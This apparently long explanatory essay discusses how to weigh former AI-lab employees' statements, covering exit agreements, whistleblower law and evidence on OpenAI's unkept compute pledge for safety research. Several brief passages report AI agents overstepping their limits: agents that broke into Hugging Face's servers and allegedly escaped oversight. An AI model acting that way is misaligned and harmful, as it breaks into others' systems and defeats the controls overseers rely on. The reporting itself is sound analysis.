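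Other studies compared what leavers say in exit interviews with what they say in later questionnaires. Joel Lefkowitz and Myron Katz did this in 1969 and found only weak agreement, according to König and colleagues. The leavers seemed to have withheld opinions and given more socially acceptable reasons in the interviews. *Assessing Intended Employee Behavior in Exit Interviews* (Giacalone, DiBattista and Duhon, 1988) describes a similar result from John Hinrichs, who studied professional employees. Over three years, the pattern of reasons in management's exit interviews did not correlate significantly with that in follow-up questionnaires.

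Fear of retribution explains some of this. A 1985 comparison by Zarandona and Camuso linked it to distorted answers, and Johns, in *Exit Interviews*, found it among ten people leaving a publishing company in Sydney. One wanted his manager to act as a referee, and another thought she might come back. All ten worried about how their comments could affect colleagues who stayed. Johns worked in the company's human resources department, so they may have been cautious with her too.

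Seniority may make people more guarded. Giacalone and colleagues asked 99 employees how fully they would discuss various topics in an exit interview, on a scale from 1 to 5. On the topic of their immediate supervisor, managers who felt positive about that person averaged 4.56, and managers who felt negative averaged 3.22. The difference was much smaller among other staff, at 3.94 against 3.67. The survey measured intentions rather than behavior in real interviews, but it suggests that a team leader who leaves politely could be holding back more than a junior colleague who does the same.

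How an employer handles the exit can also affect what people say afterwards. In a survey of 164 Germans who had resigned, König and colleagues found that those who had an exit interview felt more attached to their old employer and complained about it less, apparently because they felt fairly treated. The interviews may not have caused this, since people who resigned graciously may have been more likely to get one. Still, two researchers who saw the company refuse the same requests for compute might describe the refusals differently because one had a kind send-off and the other lost building access within the hour.

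None of this research covers public threads. Someone who denounces a former employer on X has already accepted losing a reference, and may be writing for readers who reward harshness. The findings are more useful for interpreting kind words, such as Sutskever's, which are weak evidence that he had no complaints. A later answer is not automatically the true one either, because memories change and people like to justify their decisions. The best evidence would be a specific claim that the speaker made before the quarrel and still makes years later, with no job or shares depending on it.

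### Questions to ask about any speaker

- If this claim were false, how likely would this person be to make it anyway?
- Is the motive more likely to have affected a judgement or a report that colleagues could contradict?
- Did the grievance come before the events in the complaint, or did those events cause it?
- Who employs the speaker now, when did they first discuss the job, and which companies' shares does the speaker own?
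- What did the speaker give up, and could they have had the same attention without giving it up?
- Which parts of the statement weaken the speaker's own case?
- What would the people who contradict the speaker lose by agreeing?

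## Allowing for what contracts forbid people to say

A contract can keep a former employee from publishing anything useful about whether a company kept a pledge, even if they know the answer and have no wish to protect the company. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticizing the company, while a confidentiality clause forbids disclosing internal information, whether critical or not. Until May 2024, OpenAI used both with departing employees and put equity they had already earned at risk.

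### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

OpenAI's employees often receive most of their expected pay as equity, which vests over several years. Once it has vested, they tend to assume that the company can no more take it back than it can take back last year's salary. The exit agreements worked like this:

1. An employee left and OpenAI sent termination papers. A separation letter, which the blogger Hasnain quotes from press reports, told anyone with vested equity that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep it.
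2. The exit agreement contained confidentiality terms and a non-disparagement clause that lasted for the rest of the person's life.
3. The agreement also forbade the person to acknowledge that it existed.
4. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose the vested equity.

The reporter Kelsey Piper disclosed this in Vox on 17 May 2024, the day Leike posted his thread. The blog post *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the central passage, including her sentence "Even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it." This term was the most damaging for outsiders. Readers can allow for an agreement they know someone has signed, but the ban on mentioning it meant they couldn't tell an employee who was forbidden to criticize the company from one who was content.

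OpenAI first replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that this was a change of policy. When Piper asked whether it was, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." The next day Altman acknowledged on X that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He repeated that OpenAI had never used it, said the company was already changing the language, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Even if OpenAI never took anyone's equity, the threat could have kept people quiet.

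Later evidence made Altman's account of what he knew harder to accept. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, but his own signature was on the separation letter. In a second article questioning Altman's claim, Piper published incorporation documents dated 10 April 2023, which Business Insider reported Altman had signed. According to Fortune (2025), Todor Markov, one of the safety researchers who had left, filed a court declaration in 2025 stating that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew.

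Altman's signature proves that he had the chance to read the terms, but not that he read them. Markov had joined Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, by the time he made his court declaration, but lying in a declaration is riskier than lying on X. For interpreting departures, the date Kwon gave matters more than what Altman knew. If the provision was in force from 2019, outsiders can learn less from about five years of polite or silent exits from OpenAI than it seemed at the time.

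OpenAI then told Piper that it was contacting former employees who had signed its standard exit agreement to release them from the non-disparagement clause. The release applied only to one-directional clauses, so it left out any agreement in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the person leaving. Senior people, who often know the most, are more likely to negotiate such terms. Outsiders also had trouble checking that everyone had received the message, because anyone who had not was still bound to keep quiet.

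### What Kokotajlo risked

In April 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an OpenAI agreement limiting what he could say, before the public knew that such agreements existed. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million and says that OpenAI backed down once the press covered the story.

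Kokotajlo was therefore free to criticise OpenAI, and in June 2024 he told the New York Times that the company was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first. But Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that he made only one specific complaint in that article. In it, he reported what other people thought: "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time.

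Kokotajlo had risked a fortune for the right to criticise OpenAI, but he still gave outsiders very little to check. Platformer suggested that the agreements employees sign as a condition of working at the company may have forbidden them to say more. Refusing an exit agreement does not cancel a confidentiality agreement signed on joining. But Kokotajlo may also have had few details to give, since a governance researcher would not necessarily see the records of a product test.

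### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic also used non-disparagement agreements, but on milder terms. In the summer of 2024 Oliver Habryka, who later criticised the company's promise to pause, alleged on the LessWrong forum that it had asked people to sign such agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied there that the company had never tied the agreements to vested equity. He confirmed that it had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States.

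McCandlish wrote that Anthropic's use of non-disparagement terms conflicted with its mission and that the company had been removing them since June. He said people who had already signed were free to say so, and he regretted that some agreements had been unclear on this point. He also said Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

Someone who left Anthropic before mid-2024 with a severance agreement may therefore have kept quiet for contractual reasons, though without equity at stake. Coxon gave up shares in 2026 because he left before they vested, and he would have lost them even if he had said nothing.

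### Why freedom to criticise doesn't release the figures

Releasing people from a non-disparagement clause lets them give opinions but not publish a compute budget, which a competitor could use to estimate how much a company is spending on its next model. The table shows how the two clauses apply to sentences a former safety team leader might want to publish.

| Sentence | Non-disparagement clause | Confidentiality clause |
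|---|---|---|
| "The company cares more about products than safety" | Forbids it | Allows it |
| "My team got 4% of the compute" | Forbids it if it amounts to criticism | Forbids it |
| "My team got the full 20%" | Allows it | Forbids it |
| "I think the company broke its pledge" | Forbids it | Unclear, because it hints at internal facts |

This helps to explain why departure statements tend to be harsh about attitudes and vague about amounts, although only the amounts would settle whether OpenAI kept its 20% pledge. Leike's thread fits the pattern. He criticised OpenAI openly, so if he had signed a non-disparagement clause, it did not stop him. He could still have had a contractual reason to write "sometimes" instead of giving a percentage.

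A confidentiality clause also silences people who could defend the company (third row), so the fact that no former colleague has said "we got all our chips" is not evidence of a shortfall.

The last row is harder to interpret. Someone free to criticise might risk saying, without giving a figure, that a company broke its pledge, so omitting that statement is a little more informative than omitting a figure. But a cautious person or their lawyer might well cut the statement anyway.

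Miles Brundage described another kind of restriction, OpenAI's limits on what he could publish while he worked there. Leaving let him choose his own research topics and publish the results, but it would not normally have let him reveal what he had learned in confidence. In his farewell essay, he wrote that he had told executives about gaps in OpenAI's readiness, but he did not list the gaps. Confidentiality may be the reason, or he may have thought the essay was the wrong place for a list.

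### How much silence is worth under a gag

Suppose a company promised its safety team a fixed number of chips, and the team's leader resigns. In a statement, the leader could give a figure that reveals a shortfall, complain in general terms, or offer no criticism. The table below gives invented probabilities for each kind of statement. The first number in each cell applies if the company broke its pledge, and the second applies if it kept it.

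| Clauses in force | Figure revealing a shortfall | General complaint | No criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% / 5% | 30% / 35% | 20% / 60% |
| Confidentiality only | 5% / 0.5% | 75% / 39.5% | 20% / 60% |
| Both | 0.5% / 0.05% | 7.5% / 3.95% | 92% / 96% |

The second row assumes that a confidentiality clause makes nine out of ten people who would have given a figure complain in general terms instead. The third assumes that a non-disparagement clause then silences nine out of ten of the remaining critics. The 5% in the first row allows for leaders who get the figure wrong or make it up.

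If neither clause applies, a statement without criticism is fairly good evidence that the company kept its word. The likelihood ratio is 20 ÷ 60, or 0.33, so an observer who began at 50% should lower the probability of a breach to 25%. If both clauses apply, such a statement is almost worthless as evidence, because the contract would produce it whether or not the company broke its pledge. The ratio is then 92 ÷ 96, or 0.96, and the observer should go from 50% to 49%.

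By the same reasoning, the missing number in Leike's thread is almost no evidence that OpenAI kept its pledge, because a confidentiality clause makes a number unlikely even if the company broke it. With neither clause in force, the chance that a statement contains no figure is 50% if the company broke its pledge and 95% if it kept it, a ratio of 0.53. Under a confidentiality clause, the chances are 95% and 99.5%, a ratio of 0.95.

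If a gag is secret, the observer doesn't know which row to use. Suppose there is a 50% chance that both clauses apply and a 50% chance that neither does. Averaging the two rows then gives a 56% chance of no criticism after a breach and a 78% chance if the company kept its word, for a ratio of 0.72. Before May 2024, people who assumed that OpenAI's former staff could speak freely were using a ratio of about 0.33, so they found silence much more reassuring than they should have.

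Former employees can make their silence easier to interpret by saying which restrictions apply to them. Cullen O'Keefe, who left OpenAI in 2024, said publicly that he had no non-disparagement obligations to the company. His silence on a subject is therefore more informative than most former employees', if he was in a position to know about it.

### Why vagueness is not a coded accusation

People who learn about these contracts sometimes make the opposite mistake of assuming that a vague complaint must hide a specific one, and that the speaker would confirm their suspicions if free to talk.

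In the example, a general complaint made under a confidentiality clause has a ratio of 75 ÷ 39.5, or about 1.9, and should move the observer from 50% to 66%. A figure revealing a shortfall has a ratio of 10 and should move the observer to 91%. A vague complaint deserves more weight when a clause forbids detail, because some of the people making it would otherwise have given numbers. But many others are unhappy about something else, such as the company's strategy, and have no numbers to give.

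The ratio of 1.9 could easily be too high. Suppose 60% of leaders would complain in general terms whether or not the chips arrived. Another 20% would give a figure if the company broke its pledge, and 2% would if it kept the pledge. If a confidentiality clause again turns nine out of ten figures into general complaints, the chance of a general complaint becomes 78% if the company broke its pledge and 61.8% if it didn't, and the ratio falls to about 1.3. The lower ratio may be closer to the truth for a company whose safety staff already disagree with it about many things.

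Some readers treat a figure as proof of a breach, a vague complaint as a hint of one and silence as a sign of a cover-up. All three cannot point the same way. If each ratio is multiplied by the chance of seeing that kind of statement from a company that kept its pledge, the results must add up to 1. For the confidentiality-only row:

**(0.005 × 10) + (0.395 × 1.9) + (0.6 × 0.33) ≈ 1**

If one kind of statement from a departing researcher is evidence that the company broke its pledge, another kind must be evidence that it didn't. A reader who would count every possible statement as evidence of a breach has decided the question before reading any of them.

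Reporters can sometimes learn something useful from a person bound by a confidentiality clause without asking them to break it. They can ask which clauses still apply, whether the person has asked the company for permission to speak, and whether they would like the company to publish a figure they can't disclose themselves. A former team leader who answers "yes, very much" to the last question gives outsiders more information than another remark about culture would, without revealing the figure.

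### Which disclosures the law protects

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Whistleblower laws did not help much, because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories did not involve any. The signatories asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risk, to set up anonymous reporting channels, and not to punish people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Granting the last request would have addressed the problem of missing figures, but the letter had no legal force.

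In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to federal authorities. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman that year about what the senator's office calls the "alleged use of illegally restrictive NDAs". SEC rules bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people telling the commission about possible breaches of securities law. The rules would cover a report about a broken safety pledge only if the pledge was connected to such a breach, for example if a company raised money by telling investors it was keeping a pledge it had dropped.

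California went further in September 2025 with SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer may not use a contract to prevent certain employees from reporting a violation of the law's AI safety rules or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Nor may it punish them for reporting either. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

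SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The head of a safety team would probably qualify, but the engineer who assigns chips to teams probably would not, even though that engineer might know best whether the company was keeping a compute pledge. The engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place and which protects reports of legal violations.

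The federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would cover more people. As introduced, it would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. They would need only a reasonable belief that the problem exists, and no contract could waive the protection.

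But Congress has been slow to act on the bill. Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the measure's best chance of a vote. In September the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for Congress to pass the act. By the end of that month, binding federal safeguards on AI in general had stalled, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

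| Source of protection | Who can receive the report | Does a broken voluntary pledge qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn letter | Nobody, since it only asks companies to change | No |
| SEC whistleblower rules | The SEC | Only if it involves a possible breach of securities law |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues | Yes, if it breaks the company's published safety framework or the company misleads people about it |
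| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers and certain colleagues | Only if it also breaks federal law or leaves a serious danger without a proper response |

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects a thread on X or an essay in a magazine. An employee could give California's attorney general the exact compute figures, under full legal protection, and then publish a departure statement with no numbers in it. Outsiders might never learn of the report, because SB 53 exempts such reports from the state's public records law and only requires the attorney general to publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027.

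### When a voluntary pledge becomes legally binding

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. A voluntary promise becomes enforceable if a company puts it in that framework. When Anthropic finished its evaluations three days late in 2024, it broke only its own policy. If a company now missed a deadline written into its SB 53 framework, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million, and a safety employee could report the lapse to the state. The law also gives companies a reason to write frameworks that are hard to break, with phrases like "strongly consider" where an older policy might have used "will".

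OpenAI made its 20% pledge in a 2023 announcement, two years before SB 53. Failing to deliver the compute would not violate the law unless OpenAI had also written the promise into its framework. An employee might still have something to report if the company misled the public about the pledge, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI announced today that it had delivered the full 20%, knowing it hadn't, the ban could well apply. Leaving the old promise on a web page, as it did in May 2026, is a much weaker case, and the law excuses statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

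In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control over its models, and had not done so. The group said this may have broken SB 53, California's AI safety law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). It didn't need a source inside the company to make that argument, because anyone can check whether a promised document has been published.

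California's attorney general has also sued OpenAI under the state's older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its AI agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these allegations yet. If a court agrees that false safety assurances are an unlawful business practice, more employees who know that a public promise is false will be able to report it as a violation of the law, including employees whom SB 53's narrower protections don't cover.

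### The researchers OpenAI fired in 2026

Days before Robinson resigned, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It fired them over how they had handled information, so their case concerned confidentiality. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of how its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in.

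*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but gave no details. Korbak said managers told him orally that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. Wang said she was fired for having access to an executive's email, which OpenAI had given her for recruiting and had failed to remove when she asked. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company denied the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out".

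The three researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of a story in The Information, a technology news site, about AI designs that would be harder to monitor. They also say their contacts with outsiders were part of their jobs.

SB 53 probably wouldn't protect the disclosures in dispute, whoever is right about them. Neither METR, a private non-profit, nor The Information, a news outlet, is among the recipients the law lists. Balesni's conversations with executives and board members come closer to qualifying, because the law protects some internal reports. But he would have needed to report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and the letter describes those conversations as work on joint commitments with other companies to keep AI models monitorable.

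In their letter, the researchers urge OpenAI to honour Altman's commitment of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They worry that the company will use the firings as a reason to withdraw from the commitment, but they do not accuse it of breaking a pledge. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had not abandoned the commitment, then less than a month old. Someone checking that pledge should find out what access METR and other evaluators received in the following months.

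The researchers also wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, but if they are right, those colleagues' silence has become less reassuring. That would be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals and added nothing to anyone's contract. The firings did not silence everyone, since Robinson published his essay later that month, but he had already resigned.

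## Checking the claim against other sources and later events

A contract may keep a former employee from publishing the figure that would show whether a company kept its pledge, so outsiders have to look for it elsewhere. The table ranks other sources from strongest to weakest and applies each to OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute.

| Kind of evidence | What it could show about the 20% pledge | Main weakness | What outsiders have |
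|---|---|---|---|
| Internal records | How much compute OpenAI had in July 2023 and how much each team received | Someone has to decide which work counted as alignment research | No compute budgets |
| Sworn testimony | The amounts, if the witness saw the budgets | Lawyers ask about their own case, which may concern something else | Testimony from Sutskever and Campbell, with no reported figure for the team's share |
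| Several first-hand sources | A rough amount, and how managers answered requests for more | The sources may overlap or share a blind spot | Two press investigations |
| Observable events | Whether OpenAI closed or changed the work it had promised to support | Most events have more than one explanation | The end of the superalignment team in May 2024 |
| Later incidents | Very little about compute | They can happen whether or not the company kept its pledge | OpenAI's 2026 disclosures about misbehaving agents |

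This order assumes that the witnesses were in a position to know. An oath makes lying riskier, but it doesn't add to what a witness knows. An anonymous engineer who saw the compute budget is a better source on it than a sworn witness who heard about it secondhand.

Internal records come first because people usually wrote them before anyone was arguing about the pledge. Kahn's account of how OpenAI divided up its compute suggests which ones to ask for:

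- the total compute OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023, including chips it had ordered but not received
- the quarterly allocations to the superalignment team and to any other team doing alignment research
- the team's requests for extra chips, with the replies
- any message in which an executive explained how to count the 20%

Anyone could do the division with the first two. The last may not exist. One of Kahn's sources said the team never had clear metrics for the promise. Without these documents, the best evidence on the amount comes from people who worked on or near the team.

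### What insiders said the team received

Kahn published his article on 21 May 2024, four days after Leike's thread. His half-dozen sources said that the team never got close to 20% and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. The repeated requests help to rule out the innocent explanation that the team used much less than its allowance because it didn't have enough experiments ready to run. A team in that position wouldn't keep asking for more.

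One source disagreed with the others, saying the shortage began before the board crisis. That matters a good deal for the theory that executives were punishing the team for Sutskever's vote against Altman. It matters less for whether the company broke its pledge, because all the sources agreed that there was a large shortfall. If the dissenter is right, the shortfall lasted longer. The disagreement is also mildly reassuring, since sources who had coordinated their story would probably have agreed on this too.

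Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. Those worried about their jobs presumably still had them, so Kahn was probably not relying only on people who had left in anger. But because the sources are anonymous, readers can't check what each one was in a position to see.

The second account appeared in April 2026, in a New Yorker investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes the passage on compute. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said that it actually had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". (OpenAI disputes that it kept better hardware for profitable work. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, reportedly told Leike that the commitment had never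 been realistic.)

Farrow and Marantz valued the promised 20% of compute at potentially more than a billion dollars. At that price, 1–2% of the same total would be worth at least $50 million to $100 million, or $2 million to $4 million for each of the team's 25 or so members. OpenAI stated its pledge as a percentage, so a large dollar amount doesn't show that it kept the pledge, though an executive could sincerely have thought the amount generous.

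If the four people's figure of 1–2% is a count of chips, the remark about old chips means that the team's real share of computing power was smaller and the shortfall larger. Suppose a company has 80 new chips and 20 old ones, and a new chip does three times as much work as an old one. A team with two old chips has 2% of the chips but less than 0.8% of the computing power. If the 1–2% already measures computing power, the remark doesn't change the size of the shortfall.

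OpenAI could have kept its pledge using only old chips, provided it supplied enough of them. The company promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, and its oldest cluster was very probably part of that.

The two accounts support each other without being copies. Kahn's sources compared the team's compute with OpenAI's July 2023 total, while Farrow and Marantz's sources described it as a share of a growing total. Both can be right unless OpenAI's total compute grew about tenfold or more while the team existed.

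The 1–2% range also appears in Kahn's article, where one of his sources used "1% or 2%" to illustrate the back-loaded reading of the pledge. The source may have chosen those numbers because they matched what the team was getting, which would give the figure some support from May 2024. Or readers of the article may have later remembered the numbers as the real share. Kahn could find out by asking the source.

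### Why ten sources are not ten confirmations

Six people spoke to Kahn and four to Farrow and Marantz, but that doesn't make ten people. The team had only about 25 members. If both groups were random samples from those 25, the chance that they had nobody in common would be

**C(19,4) ÷ C(25,4) = 3,876 ÷ 12,650 ≈ 31%**

where C(25,4) is the number of ways to choose four people from the team and C(19,4) is the number of ways to choose them from the 19 who didn't speak to Kahn. There would be a 69% chance that at least one person spoke to both.

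People who talk to reporters are not a random sample, though. If only ten of the 25 were willing to talk, the two groups of sources would almost certainly overlap, by 2.4 people on average, so the ten sources would be seven or eight individuals. The overlap could also be smaller than these numbers suggest, because both articles drew on people who knew the team's work but did not necessarily belong to it.

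The most important possible overlap is that Leike may be one of the four people behind the 1–2% figure. He spoke to Farrow and Marantz on the record, telling them that the compute pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". If he is also one of the four, using the figure to corroborate his complaint relies partly on his own word, though three other people would still support the figure.

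Different people can also depend on the same information. If six researchers each read the team's quarterly budget, their agreement shows that they read it correctly, but if five of them heard the number from the sixth, their agreement doesn't show that the sixth read it correctly.

Whether sources are independent greatly affects how much their reports should raise the odds of a breach. Suppose each source's report is three times as likely if OpenAI broke the pledge as if it kept it. Ten independent reports would multiply the odds of a breach by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, while ten people repeating one report would multiply them by only 3.

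In this case, most of the sources probably also lacked the same information. They knew how much compute the superalignment team received, but OpenAI had promised the compute to a research problem and expected other teams to work on it too. In AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), even Leike first said the compute was for "this effort" and then began to rephrase that as the wider alignment effort. Members of his team may not have known how many chips other groups were using to work on the problem.

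Suppose that if OpenAI kept its pledge, there is a 10% chance that it did so through other teams while everyone on superalignment honestly believed it hadn't. Suppose also that if it broke the pledge, there is a 90% chance that they would all report a shortfall. The likelihood ratio can't rise above about 9 however many of them speak, because they could all be making the same mistake. An observer who started out 50% confident that OpenAI broke the pledge would reach 90% and stay there, even if reporters found another 15 members of the team who said the same.

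An engineer who assigned chips across the whole company, or the head of another safety team, would add more than those 15, because either could say whether alignment research elsewhere made up the shortfall. The shortfall would have been large, and nobody has publicly identified a team that made it up, but the main gap in the press evidence is that it doesn't rule this out.

Articles and reports that repeat earlier ones add even less. *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) describes a long collection of evidence about the company that two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, compiled from legal complaints, social media posts, press reports and open letters, much of it already public. The collection is a useful index, but Leike's thread, an article about the thread and a watchdog report that cites both are still the testimony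 of one witness. Similarly, Mowshowitz's commentary is not a second source for the 1–2% figure, because it repeats the figure from the New Yorker.

How widely insiders repeat a claim is a poor guide to whether it is true. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a radio interview, Farrow says that people throughout the industry treated certain allegations about Altman's private life as common knowledge. He and Marantz, who spoke to more than 100 people for their article, checked the allegations for months. They found no evidence for them and learned that Altman's rivals were promoting them. Their rejection of a popular story is some reason to trust the claims they kept, including the compute figure.

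### Sworn testimony from the Musk trial

In spring 2026, several people who knew OpenAI's safety work testified under oath in a federal trial in Oakland. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, had sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying the company's nonprofit mission, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* explains.

Sutskever, who helped write the pledge, could have been an excellent witness on compute. On 11 May he testified that the superalignment team had been doing "the most important work for the long term", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman Day 9* (2026). Neither that article nor WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports him giving a figure for the team's chips. Kahn's sources said he had no access to the team's work after the board crisis, so he could have spoken from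 direct experience only about the team's first four months or so.

His interests are mixed. WIRED reports that he owns about $7 billion of OpenAI, which gives him a reason to protect the company. But he has founded a competitor, and a lawyer for OpenAI said he had been estranged from Altman and Brockman since 2023. Musk's lawyers asked to treat him as a hostile witness because of his shares. The judge refused but gave both sides extra freedom in questioning him.

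Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, posted on LessWrong, a lawyer asks why he left OpenAI. He replies, "Ultimately, I had a big new vision," and says it seemed to suit a new company better. He may have had other reasons, but anyone who cites both team leaders' departures as evidence of a broken compute pledge has to explain why one of them gave a reason unrelated to compute. CTech also published this answer, which helps confirm that he gave it but not that it was complete.

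The same deposition shows the risk of relying on second-hand evidence. In 2023 Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and the board relied on it in part when it fired Altman. Sutskever said that most or all of the memo's screenshots had come from Murati. She was also his only source for a claim about why Altman had left an earlier job, which she had heard from another executive. Sutskever never checked with that executive, and he said it "didn't occur to me" to check with the people named in one part of the memo.

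One item concerned whether the GPT-4 Turbo model had needed approval from a safety review board. Questions like this decide whether a company followed its own rules. Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported it. He had once thought he knew, but only from what others told him. He now regards second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

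Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 8* shows how such a claim can seem to gain support in court. Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that a chief executive had released that model without a safety review and falsely said that none was required. Schizer testified that a board could not accept this. His opinion concerned how serious the conduct would be, so it was not further evidence that the model had skipped a review.

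### What Rosie Campbell said about compute

Rosie Campbell testified on 7 May 2026 as a witness for Musk. She had been on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, which Brundage advised and the company broke up in late 2024. She said that while she was there, OpenAI became less focused on research and more on commercial products. She also worried that the directors who joined after the board crisis lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. When OpenAI dissolved her team, she could have looked for another job in the company, but she didn't see one that would let her continue the work. She told the court that without such work, the mission "would be difficult to achieve".

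Campbell's testimony is sworn, first-hand evidence that OpenAI's priorities changed, and it is consistent with what Leike wrote about products. It doesn't show how many chips the superalignment team received. Campbell worked on another team, and Piedmont Exedra's report of her direct testimony and cross-examination doesn't mention the 20% pledge.

Campbell's cross-examination did deal with compute, which could mislead someone searching the coverage for that word. A lawyer asked whether she understood that developing AI takes enormous computing power, like that OpenAI obtained through its deals with Microsoft. The question supported the company's argument that it had needed a for-profit arm to pay for chips. Campbell agreed that commercial products required such power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". A critic of Leike could quote her answer as a safety researcher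 admitting that safety work doesn't need many chips, but she was disputing that OpenAI's mission required so much commercial growth.

Piedmont Exedra's account of her testimony also contains a date that can't be right. According to that account, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve her team and disband superalignment. But Kahn reported in May 2024 that the company had already disbanded superalignment, and WIRED gives the same month. Piedmont Exedra's own article on Sutskever's testimony, published after the next day of the trial, puts the closure shortly after he left in May. Campbell may have misspoken, or the reporter may have conflated two events, and the court transcript would show which.

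The error would change the analysis of the pledge. If superalignment had lasted until December 2024, it would have existed for about 17 months instead of ten, and the pledge's first full year would have ended while the team was still running. If OpenAI had missed that year's total, it would already have broken the pledge on the 20%-a-year reading, whether or not it could have caught up later. The team would also have continued for seven months after Leike left, which would weaken the idea that his departure and its closure were parts of the same collapse.

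OpenAI's side also had a witness on safety, Jeremy Kolter, an AI safety researcher who joined the company's board in August 2024. He testified that "it has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety". KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that he put the number of people working on safety at about 200. His testimony is as hard to apply to the pledge as Campbell's. He arrived three months after the superalignment team closed, and his headcount doesn't show how many chips the team received. Several of the teams he listed work on safeguards for current models, which OpenAI's 2023 announcement treated as separate from the promised research.

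### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had filed his claims too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

OpenAI won the case because the claims were filed too late. American law sets deadlines for lawsuits, in this case two to three years, and a claim that misses the deadline fails even if the defendant did what the plaintiff alleges. The court therefore did not need to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, and the verdict does not prove that the company kept its promises.

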